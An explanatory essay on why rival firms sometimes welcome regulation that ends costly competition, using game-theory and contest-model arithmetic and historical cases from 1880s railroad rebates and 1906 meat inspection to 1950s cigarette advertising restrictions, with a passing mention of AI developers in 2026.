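# Regulation that rival firms welcomed to end costly competition, from cigarette advertising to AI

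## How a rule can profit the firms it restricts

In July 1969 the American cigarette makers offered to stop advertising on television and radio, their main outlets. In return, they asked only that Congress shield them from the antitrust laws while they withdrew together (Doron 1979, *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned*).

Companies usually resist rules that limit what they may do, but economists offer two main reasons why such a rule can raise their profits. It may end a spending war, in which firms spend to take customers from each other and much of the spending cancels out. Or it may burden small and future competitors more than incumbents, the firms already established when the government makes the rule. People have argued over which reason explains why American railroads sought federal rules in the 1880s and why AI developers asked for binding limits in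 2026.

### Why a promise to stop does not hold

Alfred Marshall complained in 1919 that most competitive advertisements "waste much of their force in neutralizing the force of rivals" (reprinted in Conversable Economist's *The Case For and Against Advertising*, 2012). A. C. Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare*, compared the outlay to spending on national armaments. Each rival gets something for its money, but if two rivals make equal efforts to win the public from each other, the result is the same as if neither had tried.

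The prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory, shows why firms keep advertising even when they know it is wasteful. Suppose two firms share $100 million a year in profit before advertising costs, and a campaign costs $30 million. If both firms advertise, or neither does, they split the $100 million evenly, but a firm that advertises alone takes 90 percent of it. The table shows each firm's profit in millions of dollars.

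| | B does not advertise | B advertises |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not advertise** | A 50, B 50 | A 10, B 60 |
| **A advertises** | A 60, B 10 | A 20, B 20 |

If firm B stays silent, firm A earns 60 by advertising and 50 by staying silent. If B advertises, A earns 20 by advertising and 10 by staying silent. A therefore advertises whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, so each earns 20, when each could have earned 50 if both had stayed silent.

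The firms could promise each other to stop advertising, but the promise would not change any of the figures. A firm can still earn 60 by cheating if it trusts its rival to keep the promise, and it has to advertise in self-defence if it doesn't. Real firms compete year after year, so the threat of renewed advertising can sustain an agreement for a while. That threat weakens as the number of firms grows, and is weaker still where a firm that cheats can win customers who stay loyal long after its rivals have resumed advertising.

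Pigou pointed out that barristers, doctors and members of the London Stock Exchange had all managed to agree not to advertise. But they belonged to bodies that could discipline or expel them, and manufacturers generally do not. Where such agreements failed, Pigou suggested that the state might tax or prohibit competitive advertising. The state would then be an outside enforcer, able to make every competitor keep to a limit that none would keep alone.

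American firms have a further reason to go to the government, because a private pact may be a crime. Section 1 of the *Sherman Act* of 1890 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A violation is now a felony, punishable by a fine of up to $100 million for a corporation, or up to $1 million and ten years in prison for an individual. However, the Supreme Court long ago limited the act to unreasonable restraints, according to the Federal Trade Commission's guide to the antitrust laws, though some kinds of agreement are almost always illegal.

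An agreement to advertise less falls in the uncertain middle. According to the FTC, competitors who restrict the amount or content of truthful advertising may break the law if the restriction harms competition and has no reasonable business justification. The agency once challenged an association of arbitrators whose code banned nearly all advertising, and the association gave way. A joint withdrawal from television might have survived in court, but no company lawyer could have guaranteed it, and a firm can hardly sue its rivals for breaking a contract that the law may treat as a conspiracy. (AI developers who wanted to slow down together in 2026 had the same statute to worry about.)

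Such firms have two remedies. One is an antitrust exemption, which lets competitors make an agreement that competition law might otherwise forbid. It removes the risk of prosecution but not the temptation to cheat. The other remedy, a statute that bans the advertising, deals with both problems.

### How much a spending war costs

The table has only two firms and a yes-or-no choice. To handle more firms and any level of spending, economists use a contest model that Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980 and that Corchón (2007), in *The theory of contests*, surveys. In its simplest form *n* equal firms compete for a fixed profit *V*. Each chooses how much to spend, and its share of *V* is

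its own spending to the power *r* ÷ the sum of every firm's spending to the power *r*.

The exponent *r* measures how strongly spending moves customers. At *r* = 1, a firm that does a fifth of the spending gets a fifth of the profit. At *r* = 0, spending has no effect.

Each firm spends until its last dollar brings in exactly one dollar. When every firm spends the same amount *x*, one more dollar from any one firm brings in r(n−1)V/(n²x). Setting this equal to 1 gives the equilibrium, where each firm spends r(n−1)V/n² and none can gain by changing its spending alone. Each firm's share is still V/n, the same as if no firm had spent anything, so after subtracting its spending it keeps V(n − r(n−1))/n².

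Suppose six firms compete for $360 million a year.

| | *r* | Each firm spends | Each firm keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1 | $50 million | $10 million |
| Ban on the most effective medium | 0.5 | $25 million | $35 million |
| Ban on all advertising | none | nothing | $60 million |

Without a rule, the six firms spend $300 million to divide $360 million. A complete ban saves them the whole $300 million. The middle row is closer to a broadcast ban, which leaves newspapers, magazines and billboards open. Such a ban doesn't cap spending on those media, but the firms spend less because a dollar there wins fewer customers, which the lower *r* represents.

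The waste grows with the number of rivals. Two firms competing for the same $360 million at *r* = 1 would spend $90 million each and keep $90 million each, so a full ban would double their profit, whereas it multiplies the six firms' profit by six. The waste also grows as the public becomes more responsive. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives n/(n−1) as the value of *r* at which profit falls to zero, which is 1.2 for six firms.

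In the model, Corchón shows that zero spending can never be an equilibrium, because a firm whose rivals spend nothing can take the whole prize by spending even a tiny amount. A pact that allows a little advertising is hardly more stable. If six firms agree to spend $1 million each, each keeps $59 million. A firm that breaks the pact does best by spending about $37 million, which leaves it with about $280 million. The other five then keep about $7.5 million each, less than they had in the open contest.

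Real smokers do not desert five brands because a sixth has bought more air time, and the sixfold gain from a ban owes a good deal to the example's round numbers. Wall Street's estimates were smaller but still large. Doron cites a 1968 report by the brokers Smith, Barney, which estimated that a broadcast ban would have raised that year's earnings per share by roughly 25 percent at R. J. Reynolds and by more than 60 percent at the smaller Liggett and Myers and P. Lorillard. Mesak and Darrat (1993), in *A Competitive Advertising Model*, fitted a different model of rivalry to data on filter and non-filter cigarettes and found signs of over-advertising, which gives some statistical support to the idea that the industry spent too much for its own good.

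### When the gain disappears

The arithmetic assumes that the profit at stake stays the same whatever the firms spend. If advertising also brings in new customers, a ban shrinks the market, and the firms gain only if they lose less profit on sales than they save on advertising. In the example, a complete ban would hurt the six firms only if they lost more than $300 million of the $360 million profit at stake.

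In Corchón's more general version of the model, spending enlarges the prize, but this growth does not necessarily leave the firms better off. If every dollar of advertising adds 50 cents to the profit available, starting from $360 million and with *r* = 1, each firm now spends $100 million, the prize grows to $660 million, and each firm again keeps $10 million. The growth has only led the firms to spend more, and a ban would still leave each with $60 million. The case for a ban fails when a dollar of advertising adds more than a dollar to the industry's profits, which is plausible for a new product that few people have heard of. Doron thought this implausible for cigarettes, since in that account the companies advertised to move smokers between brands and hardly at all to create new smokers.

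A competitor outside the rule can also undo it, because it is in the same position as the cheat in the example above. If the law held five firms to $1 million each and left a sixth alone, the sixth would take most of the market. With a looser limit, the restricted firms can still gain. If the five were capped at $25 million each, the sixth would spend about $87 million and keep about $61 million, while the five would keep about $17 million each, more than the $10 million they had with no rule. They would still have good reason to ask the government to bring the sixth firm in. The cigarette makers hardly faced this problem, because six companies held over 99 percent of the market.

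The firms may move their spending to other kinds of promotion. If coupons, sponsorship and magazine advertisements win customers as well as television did, *r* stays at 1, each firm goes back to spending $50 million, and the ban saves nothing. The firms might also cut prices, which would reduce the profit available and pass some of the savings to customers. Doron argued that cigarette companies had little room to cut prices. They made about a cent and a half on a pack, so a one-cent cut would have taken two-thirds of their profit.

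Finally, equal rivals all gain from a ban, but a much stronger firm may prefer to keep competing. In Corchón's two-firm case, if a ban would split the market evenly, the stronger firm does better without it once the market is worth more than about 2.4 times as much to it as to its rival. Suppose the whole market is worth $300 million to one firm and $100 million to the other. The stronger firm keeps about $169 million by competing and would have $150 million under an even split. A ban that froze the shares the two firms had already won would leave it with $225 million. So a market leader's view of an advertising ban ought to depend on whether it expects to keep its customers when the advertising stops.

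### Raising rivals' costs

A rule can also benefit a firm by hurting its competitors. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) analyses how a company can gain by making its competitors' business more expensive, even at some cost to itself. A company can do this through private tactics, such as persuading suppliers to boycott a competitor, but product standards and other government regulations can have the same effect. A mandatory standard may shut rivals out while costing the firm that wanted it almost nothing.

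Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. When a measure raises the small firms' costs, they produce less and the market price goes up. The dominant firm profits if the price rises by more than its own average cost does, because it then makes more on each unit even if it sells no more units.

How far the price rises depends on how buyers and the small firms respond. Let *s* be the large firm's market share, *e* the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent, and *f* the percentage by which the small firms increase their output in response to the same rise. Suppose a rule raises the small firms' marginal cost, which is the cost of making one more unit. If the large firm's output stays the same, the price rises by that increase divided by 1 + e/((1−s)f). With a share of 60 percent, *e* = 0.4 and *f* = 1, the divisor is 2. A rule that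 adds 10 cents a unit to the small firms' marginal cost then raises the price by 5 cents, and the large firm profits if the rule costs it less than 5 cents a unit. If buyers would stop buying at the slightest increase, the price cannot rise and the large firm cannot profit from the rule in this way.

Much of the cost of regulation does not vary with output. Testing, reporting and legal advice may cost about the same for a company of any size. Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that earlier theory dealt mostly with costs that rise with each unit produced, whereas a fixed cost drives small firms out or keeps new ones from starting.

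If a rule costs every company $10 million a year, a large firm selling a billion packs a year pays 1 cent a pack, while a small firm selling 50 million pays 20 cents. The small firm closes if it was making only 10 cents a pack. If the price then rises by 3 cents because there are fewer sellers, the large firm gains 2 cents a pack, or $20 million a year, before counting any customers it picks up from the closed firm. If the price rises by only half a cent, the large firm loses $5 million a year and would have done better to oppose the rule.

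Salop and Scheffman make two points that show how this route to profit overlaps with ending a spending war. First, if something already keeps newcomers out, a rule that raises every firm's costs equally can still increase the whole industry's profits, provided that buyers are not very sensitive to price and marginal costs rise by more than average costs. Second, advertising can raise rivals' costs. If the most efficient advertiser expands its campaign and weaker firms have to match it at greater expense, the stronger firm may gain even though the campaign brings in no extra sales. An advertising ban would prevent the stronger firm from doing this.

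### Industries that acquire regulation

Salop and Scheffman were writing about competition law. The broader claim that industries seek regulation came from George Stigler, a University of Chicago economist. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for the industry's benefit, rejecting the view that governments regulate to protect the public.

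In Stigler's account, the state has a power to coerce that companies lack, and an industry can put that power to four uses. It can ask for cash, control over the entry of new firms, measures against substitute products (or in favour of complementary ones), and fixed prices. New firms would come in to share any cash, which makes it less attractive than it sounds. Stigler used this to explain why oil refiners wanted import quotas, which cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, when $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the refiners.

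One of Stigler's examples closely resembles the cigarette case. The Securities and Exchange Commission was about to receive the power to limit mutual funds' selling costs. Stigler expected the limit to benefit large funds by holding back the growth of small ones, which would in turn reduce the large funds' selling costs.

Stigler's explanation of why a democracy would agree to such measures draws partly on the economist Mancur Olson. A compact group of producers can organise, lobby and pay for campaigns more easily than a scattered mass of consumers can, as ProMarket (2021), a publication on competition and regulation, explains. But producers do not get everything they want, because politics gives small firms more weight than the market does. In 1959, for example, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily use of oil, while the largest received only 3.8 percent.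 A large firm that asks the legislature for a rule to burden its small rivals may therefore get one that favours them.

Later writers attached the phrase "regulatory capture" to this theory, meaning that a rule or regulator is bent to favour the regulated firms over the public. Stigler's article never used the phrase, according to Carrigan and Coglianese in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. A fiftieth-anniversary critique in ProMarket charged that the article "overclaims", citing its most famous sentence as the chief example. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version of the theory, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), in which a rule may do good on balance and still weaken competition. For example, large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small innovators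 can, and the expense of complying with the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the business. The milder version is more useful here because one can ask who profited from a rule without first showing that it was bad for the public.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had reviewed proposed regulations inside the federal government, explained how rules that profit the firms they restrict win political support. Yandle had expected companies to welcome help in getting rid of expensive rules, but found that some were afraid of losing them. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle 1983) begins its explanation with laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because they shut down the legal competition. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to act, and the bootleggers give them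 resources.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called the theory "perhaps novel but crude". It is still useful for judging evidence about a rule's supporters. Those who support the rule on moral grounds may be entirely sincere, but their sincerity does not show why companies want the same rule. The fact that companies profit also does not show that the moral case is wrong.

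### Telling relief from exclusion

A firm may support a rule because the rule ends spending or risk-taking that competition forces on every firm (a relief motive), or because the rule burdens smaller or future rivals more than the firm itself (an exclusion motive). A firm can have both motives, and its public statements are seldom enough to tell them apart, since a firm with either will talk about health, safety or fairness. The details of the rule it asks for are better evidence.

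A firm that wants relief from costly competition needs a rule that limits the activity driving up its costs, and the rule has to bind the firm itself as well as its rivals. It will care a great deal about enforcement and starting dates, because a rival that stops a few months late can take customers in the meantime. It will want the rule to cover obvious substitutes for the banned activity and every competitor strong enough to win business from it, including foreign ones. It has little reason to insist on licences or paperwork. It can tolerate an exemption for firms too small to make the larger ones resume competing. If it trusts its competitors, it may settle for an antitrust exemption that lets them agree on the limit themselves, without a new law.

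A firm that wants to exclude competitors will favour a different kind of rule, one with fixed costs, licences and technical standards it already meets, and lenient terms for products already on sale. Its main business can then carry on much as before. The firm will oppose an exemption for small companies, which would defeat the purpose. An antitrust exemption alone does little for it, because permission to make a pact puts no burden on companies outside the pact.

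The ban on broadcast cigarette advertising can be seen as both relief from costly competition and a barrier to entry. It looks like relief because it limited the contested spending and applied to every manufacturer alike. Doron nevertheless counted it as a barrier because a new company could hardly break into the market without national advertising, while the established brands were already household names. In such a case, it helps to ask how the firms would respond to an amendment that kept the limit on their own advertising but let newcomers in, for instance by allowing a new company to advertise on air for a limited period. A firm that wanted only relief could accept that, as long as the allowance was too small to restart the costly competition.

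## Railroads and meat packers that sought federal rules, 1887 to 1906

American railroads in the 1880s competed on price rather than through advertising, but their problem was much like the cigarette makers'. Any one line could win freight with a discount, but when every line discounted, together they carried the same freight as before for less money.

A railroad must pay for its track, stations and debts whether its trains run full or empty, but carrying one more carload costs little, so it gains from taking that carload at almost any price. Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1987), in *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*, describe two kinds of market. Several railroads competed for long hauls between major terminals, such as Chicago and the big eastern ports, and rates swung widely. Shippers on short hauls, which began or ended at a smaller place, often had only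 one railroad to use and paid close to a monopoly price.

Large shippers on the competitive routes could demand rebates, usually secret refunds of part of the published rate. The rail network was overbuilt, so a shipper could easily threaten to move its business to another line, according to the Theodore Roosevelt Center's *The Elkins Act*. Smaller producers complained that rebates to customers such as John D. Rockefeller put them at a disadvantage.

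Suppose two railroads charge $50 a carload, and each extra carload costs $20 to carry. A large shipper divides 10,000 carloads a year equally between them, which gives each railroad $150,000 towards its fixed costs. The shipper then offers one of them all its freight in return for a rebate of $10 a carload. That railroad would make $200,000 and its rival nothing, so the rival offers the same rebate to win back its half. Each now makes $100,000. The shipper can repeat the threat until the price is close to $20 and almost nothing is left to pay for the track.

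The railroads tried to prevent this with pools, agreements to share traffic or revenue in fixed proportions. Albert Fink ran pools that based each line's share on its past business and adjusted it later, according to a 2015 Econlib article by Robert Bradley and Roger Donway. A railroad that had to hand over whatever it earned above its share had no reason to offer a rebate. But a line could hide its rebates or refuse to pay, and the courts would not enforce a pooling contract under the common law. Fink hoped that Congress would eventually make these contracts enforceable.

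### What the railroads got in 1887

Congress considered more than 150 railroad bills over nearly twenty years before it passed the Interstate Commerce Act, according to vLex's *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)*. The final bill was a compromise between Senator Shelby Cullom of Illinois and Representative John Reagan of Texas. Cullom wanted an expert commission and tried to let the railroads pool their traffic. Reagan wanted fixed rules that shippers could enforce in court (Olmstead and Rhode 2019, *The Origins of Economic Regulation in the United States*). Cullom got the Interstate Commerce Commission but lost on pooling, which the act prohibited. The act also banned rebates and required railroads to publish their rates. The commission could set aside an unjust rate but could not replace it.

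Reagan got a clause that stopped a railroad from charging more for a short haul than for a longer one over the same line in the same direction. Gilligan and colleagues show how this could raise the railroads' profits. Suppose that one of the two railroads in the example also carries 10,000 carloads a year from towns along its route that have no other line, at the same $50 rate. Cutting the long-haul rate to $40 would win the large shipper's other 5,000 carloads and bring in an extra $50,000. But the clause would also limit the towns' rate to $40, costing the railroad $100,000. The railroad would therefore lose $50,000 overall by cutting its rate, even if its rival never responded.

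The clause also had a cost for the railroads, which had been charging the towns more than they charged on competitive routes and now had to close the gap. In the model, local rates always fall, long-haul rates rise unless competition is perfect, and profits may rise or fall. In practice, short-haul rates fell, by 15 to 30 percent according to Olmstead and Rhode, and long-haul rates rose, as the model predicts. Some economic historians attribute the long-haul increase to strong demand for rail transport in those years, so the rates alone cannot show that the act helped the railroads.

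### Why a railroad would outlaw its own discounts

Supreme Court decisions in 1897 took away much of the commission's power, and rebating revived. The Pennsylvania Railroad resented shippers' demands for rebates, and its president then drafted a stronger law, the Elkins Act, according to dwkcommentaries' *Federal Regulation of Railroads During U.S. President Theodore Roosevelt’s First Term (1901-1905)* (2014). Other railroads supported it for the same reason. The act passed the Senate unanimously and the House by 250 to 6, and Roosevelt signed it on 19 February 1903.

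The Elkins Act of 1903 made any departure from the published rates a crime, whether the railroad gave a rebate to one customer or a reduction to all, as Gordon explains in *Elkins Act 32 Stat. 847 (1903)*. It also made shippers who took rebates liable along with the railroads that gave them.

The law's first benefit to railroads was letting them refuse rebates without losing customers. In the example, each railroad gives the $10 rebate only because the other will. If both expect prosecution for giving it, both refuse, and each makes $150,000 instead of $100,000. They lose little traffic by refusing, since most of the freight still has to go by rail. The shipper also has less bargaining power, because it risks prosecution if it accepts a better offer from the other railroad.

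The law also made price cuts harder to hide. A railroad could still lower its published rate, but its rivals would see the new rate and could match it before much freight moved. Every customer on the route would get the lower rate, whereas a secret rebate went only to the one threatening to leave. In effect, the government was now policing the kind of cheating that had broken up the pools. By late 1904 critics were complaining that the act had reduced rebates but made it easier for railroads to fix prices, according to dwkcommentaries' *Federal Regulation of the Railroads in U.S. President Theodore Roosevelt’s Second Term*.

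### Kolko's claim

The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulations, 1877-1916* (Kolko 2015, first published in 1965) that the railroads had encouraged federal action and relied on it to solve their economic problems. Historians had long held that farmers and other shippers forced regulation on railroads that bitterly resisted it, according to *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916* (Harbeson 1967). In Kolko's account, the 1887 act was meant to enforce a cartel the railroads could not maintain themselves, and the large meat packers were behind the inspection law of 1906. His challenge to the older view came some years before Stigler's general theory that industries acquire regulation.

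Bradley and Donway checked some of Kolko's quotations and found them misleading. In one, Fink appears to tell Congress in 1882 that its "first step" should be to legalise pools, but he was describing what the government should do if voluntary efforts failed. He added on the next page that it had better not interfere for the present, and perhaps never. Charles Francis Adams, the president of the Union Pacific, first recommended a commission that could only investigate and report. He yielded when senators made clear that this would not be enough. So some of the support Kolko found came from men who feared a harsher law.

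Bradley and Donway write as defenders of free markets, and they had to correct an allegation in their earlier critique, *Reconsidering Gabriel Kolko* (Bradley and Donway 2013). Their point about Fink still holds, but it does not refute all of Kolko's case, because Fink did want the courts to enforce pools eventually.

Share prices offer a test that does not depend on what railroad men told Congress. Gilligan and colleagues ran an event study, which compares returns around an event with the returns investors would otherwise have expected. They used monthly returns from 1884 to 1888 for five regional groups of railroads and a group of coal companies, which mostly shipped over short hauls, and looked at two events. The first was the Supreme Court's *Wabash* decision of October 1886, which struck down state regulation of interstate rates and made a federal law likely. The second was the start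 of the commission's work in April and May 1887. The table gives the abnormal return, in percent, for the two events together.

| Group | Abnormal return |
|---|---|
| Coal companies | 15.8 |
| Southern railroads | 13.1 |
| Railroads in the Chicago-to-seaboard cartel | 11.0 |
| Western railroads | 4.6 |
| Mainly short-haul railroads | 4.1 |
| Iowa railroads | 2.3 |

Investors apparently expected both the railroads and some of their customers to gain. The southern lines, which reportedly had the most successful cartel, gained more than any other railroads. If the act had worked mainly by supporting cartels, the railroads whose cartels kept failing should have gained most. Across the groups, gains were larger where railroads earned a higher return on capital, which Gilligan and colleagues took as a sign of local monopoly. They concluded that the short-haul clause had raised profits more than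 any help with collusion had. With only five groups of railroads, however, one unusual region could produce that pattern.

Prager (1989), in *Using Stock Price Data to Measure the Effects of Regulation*, also found that the act raised railroad share prices, and that the prices fell when courts curbed the commission in the 1890s. Prager took this as support for Kolko's view. Both studies conclude that investors thought the act was good for railroads, but they give different reasons. Neither can show that railroads caused Congress to pass it, because companies can benefit from laws they did not seek.

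The railroads did not write the 1887 act alone, and they failed to get the pooling they wanted. The federal campaign began in 1876, when independent oil producers persuaded a Pennsylvania congressman to introduce a bill against rebates. Gilligan and colleagues describe a House dominated by short-haul shippers and a Senate dominated by railroads, so neither side could pass a bill without the other. Olmstead and Rhode report a rival analysis in which party and region explain the votes better than local economic interests do. According to MasterResource, a free-market energy blog, the railroad historian Maury Klein judged Kolko's version of capture "pretty thoroughly demolished". That judgment is fair for the 1887 act, but the Elkins Act fits Kolko's thesis much better.

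The Hepburn Act of 1906 gave the Interstate Commerce Commission power to set maximum railroad rates. In *Understanding the Rise of Regulation during the Progressive Era*, the economist Marc Law (2024) describes how the commission came to side with shippers over railroads and refused to let rates rise with costs, which eventually pushed railroads into insolvency.

### Meat inspection

The large Chicago meat packers, led by Armour, Swift and Morris, needed customers to believe that their meat was safe. Germany and other European countries banned American pork between 1879 and 1881 over fears of disease, and American meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million in 1882, according to *Playing the Defense* (Newman, 2024). Government certification might reopen those markets when the packers' own assurances could not.

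The packers came to this view slowly. In 1884 they fought the creation of the Bureau of Animal Industry, the federal agency that later ran meat inspection, and denied that American cattle had a serious disease problem. That same year, one of their lobbyists proposed voluntary inspection of exports at the packers' own expense. By 1891 a law gave them better terms, with taxpayers paying for compulsory inspection of exports and optional inspection of meat sold across state lines. Libecap (1992), in *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection*, traces the law partly to other supporters, local slaughterhouses and farmers who feared the packers' power.

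Several countries lifted their bans, and exports recovered to $114 million by 1900. But the packers disliked losing the value of carcasses that inspectors condemned while small competitors without inspectors could sell similar meat.

Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, published in February 1906, described filthy conditions in the Chicago plants, and meat sales fell. Senator Albert Beveridge proposed strict inspection at the packers' expense, and the Senate passed his bill in May. The packers' allies in the House replaced it with one under which taxpayers would keep paying for inspection. Thomas Wilson, who spoke for the large packers, told the House committee that they would accept any number of inspectors "provided we do not have to pay for them". He also complained that small firms had "a tremendous advantage" because they bore no losses from condemned meat. The final act required inspection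 of all meat sold abroad or across state lines, added sanitary standards and kept inspection publicly funded.

Kolko held that the packers had sought the law. Newman, a fellow of the libertarian Mises Institute and a critic of the law, argues instead that the packers were reacting to a hostile bill and supported the law only after changing it in their favour.

The law seems to have been harder on small packers. Large plants already met most of the sanitary standards, while small ones had to rebuild or buy separate machinery for different products. The Department of Agriculture could also decide that a plant was too small to justify an inspector, which shut it out of interstate trade. This power mattered more than who paid for inspection, since free inspection would have helped any small packer that could get it. Newman reports that the number of interstate packers fell from 923 in 1906 to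 300 in 1910, while Armour's profits rose from 6 percent of its net worth to over 9 percent.

The law is not known to have caused all of that drop. A packer that left interstate trade could still sell within its own state, and the number of packing firms had already fallen from 1,367 to 1,080 between 1889 and 1899. The Chicago packers' share of federally inspected slaughter rose only from 60 percent in 1908 to 69 percent in 1919, after a wartime boom in demand, and fell back to 58 percent by 1929. The law also did little to help exports, which fell from $115 million in 1906 to $68 million in 1914.

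Law points out that inspection may have made the market work better even if it favoured the large packers, because buyers could not easily recognise diseased meat. *The “Tuberculous Cattle Trust”* (Olmstead and Rhode 2004) describes a dealer who exposed thousands of dairy herds and families to bovine tuberculosis. Olmstead and Rhode later estimated that eliminating Texas fever, a cattle disease, returned between 9 and 20 times its cost. That estimate covers disease control on farms and railroads rather than inspection in packing plants, and Lamoreaux and Coclanis (2019), in *Roundtable Review*, call the book containing it "unabashedly upbeat" about regulation.

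### Relief or exclusion

The Elkins Act is good evidence that railroads wanted relief from costly competition. They asked for criminal penalties on discounts they were giving, and the act put no special burden on new lines. It may have hurt weaker railroads that needed discounts to attract freight, and the Theodore Roosevelt Center notes that support came mainly from larger companies. But the Pennsylvania Railroad's complaint was about shippers who demanded rebates. The evidence for 1887 is weaker. The railroads' wish for enforceable pools shows the same motive, but Congress refused to allow them, and some railroad men were only trying to avoid something worse.

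The packers mainly wanted the government to guarantee their meat at public expense, which is a different aim from ending a spending war or shutting out rivals. Their demand that small firms come under the same rules suggests that they also wanted to exclude competitors, and Wilson's testimony is direct evidence of that motive. But the demand has another possible explanation, because the large packers were already losing condemned carcasses that their uninspected competitors could sell. The record supports the view that the packers welcomed exclusion as a benefit once a law was coming, but not that exclusion was the reason for the law.

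## Cigarette makers under federal advertising rules, 1950 to 1968

In the 1950s, some cigarette advertising took smokers from rival brands but also frightened people out of smoking. The railroads had not faced this problem, because a secret rebate took freight from a rival line without persuading anyone to stop shipping goods.

Six companies made nearly all American cigarettes. In 1952 American Tobacco and R. J. Reynolds together had 59 percent of the market, Liggett and Myers 20 percent, Philip Morris 9 percent, and P. Lorillard and Brown and Williamson 6 percent each (Calfee, *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970*, 1985). With little room to cut prices, the companies competed by advertising and, from the early 1950s, by introducing new brands.

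### Advertising that frightened smokers

Cigarette companies had hinted for decades that other brands were bad for the throat. Chesterfield promised "Not a cough in a carload", and Philip Morris offered relief from "smoker's cough". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued most of the large makers over such claims in 1942 and 1943, but the main cases lasted until the early 1950s, and the orders covered only the brands they named. By the time the FTC could issue an order, the company had usually switched to another campaign, according to Time's *New Rules for Cigarettes*.

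In 1950 medical studies found that lung cancer patients were disproportionately smokers, and in 1953 researchers caused cancer in laboratory animals with tar from cigarette smoke. By then Lorillard had introduced Kent, a filter brand that no order covered. The company promised "real health protection" and showed television viewers the dark stain that smoke left on the filter. Philip Morris said its cigarette "takes the fear out of smoking", and Liggett and Myers called its new L&M filter "just what the doctor ordered".

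Calfee, an economist at the FTC, explained that a small cigarette company could gain by reminding customers that its product might kill them, because it would bear only a small part of the industry's lost sales. Suppose a campaign cuts every brand's sales by 2 percent but wins the advertiser new customers worth 0.5 percent of the whole market. A firm with 6 percent of the market loses sales equal to 0.12 percent of the market and gains 0.5 percent, while a firm with 30 percent loses 0.6 percent, more than it gains. The campaign therefore raises sales for any firm with less than a quarter of the market. The four smaller companies did use what the trade called fear advertising, while American and Reynolds avoided it.

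Cigarette sales per person fell by 2.8 percent in 1953 and 6.1 percent in 1954. *Business Week* wrote, "No one will put his guns on the table until the others do." Philip Morris once tried a milder campaign, but its sales faltered and it went back to advertising that played on fear. Brown and Williamson, which advertised filters more aggressively than anyone else, was the only one of the six companies to sell more cigarettes in 1954.

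Competitive advertising ordinarily just wastes money, but this advertising also reduced total cigarette sales, so the firms could gain from a truce even if it saved them nothing on advertising. How much it reduced sales is less certain. Calfee blames the advertising for much of the drop, partly because stronger medical evidence in 1957 and 1964 hurt sales less. But the reports of the early 1950s gave many smokers their first serious warning about cancer, and later reports repeated a warning they already knew. The effects of the advertising and the news cannot be separated using the sales figures.

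### The 1955 guides and the 1960 ban

In September 1954 the FTC told the large cigarette makers that it intended to enforce new advertising guides, which it published a year later. The guides barred references to the throat, lungs, digestion, nerves or doctors, as well as claims about tar and nicotine without "competent scientific proof" of a significant difference between brands. Companies could still advertise taste and pleasure. The guides went further than existing law because they required companies to prove their claims, whereas the FTC normally had to prove a claim false. *Business Week* thought the agency was counting on the industry's worry about the cancer scare to secure compliance.

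Most of the companies agreed quickly. They had begun to cut back on fear advertising before the FTC approached them, and the trade press had noticed the decline as early as June 1954. The guides therefore probably did more to preserve the truce than to start it. Sales recovered in 1955 and rose every year for the next dozen years except 1964.

The truce also left companies little reason to make filters that worked. Filter brands grew from 10 percent of the market in 1954 to about 35 percent in 1957, but a company could not advertise how much tar its filter removed. Lorillard weakened Kent's filter as it began to advertise the brand's taste instead, and by 1957 Kent gave off more tar than the company's unfiltered Old Gold.

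*Consumer Reports* and *Reader's Digest* published measurements that year showing that many filters did little, and a congressional subcommittee held hearings. Companies improved their cigarettes and began to advertise their tar and nicotine figures, in a contest known as the tar derby. A typical claim was "Today's Marlboro -- 22% less tar, 34% less nicotine". The FTC apparently tolerated these claims because they were now based on laboratory tests. Average nicotine per cigarette, weighted by sales, fell from 2.76 milligrams in 1957 to 1.82 in 1959. Once again it was the smaller firms that advertised, while American and Reynolds improved their filters but kept the figures out of their advertisements.

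The tar derby was closer to an ordinary spending war, because it did not stop total sales from rising. It was still expensive. The industry spent record amounts on advertising in 1958 and 1959, and five of the six companies launched new filter brands in 1959 alone.

In December 1959 the FTC told cigarette makers that it would treat any claim of low tar or nicotine as a health claim and would require evidence that the reduction made smokers healthier. Lung cancer develops so slowly that nobody could have produced such evidence for many years. In February 1960 the FTC's chairman, Earl Kintner, announced that all the makers had agreed to drop the claims. Time reported that filter cigarettes by then made up more than half of all cigarettes sold.

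Kintner argued that the ban would put no company at a disadvantage, because all had agreed to it. But American and Reynolds had almost nothing to change, while Liggett & Myers and Brown & Williamson had recently launched low-tar brands whose main advantage they could no longer advertise. Press accounts suggested that Brown & Williamson resisted strongly before giving in.

### What the restrictions were worth to investors

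Scheraga and Calfee ran event studies on the major cigarette makers' share returns in six periods between 1950 and 1965 (*The industry effects of information and regulation in the cigarette market*, 1996).

| Event | Effect on share returns |
|---|---|
| Cancer scare of 1950 | Loss |
| Fear advertising, 1953 to 1954 | Loss |
| End of fear advertising, at the time of the FTC guides | Recovery, larger firms favoured |
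| Ban on tar and nicotine claims, 1960 | Recovery, larger firms favoured |
| Report on smoking by Britain's Royal College of Physicians, 1962 | Loss |
| US Surgeon General's report of 1964 and the labelling laws that followed | No significant effect |

Investors apparently thought both restrictions were good for the industry. The large firms gained more, probably because small firms had lost their best way to take customers from them. The restrictions therefore relieved the industry of damaging competition and protected its leaders from smaller rivals.

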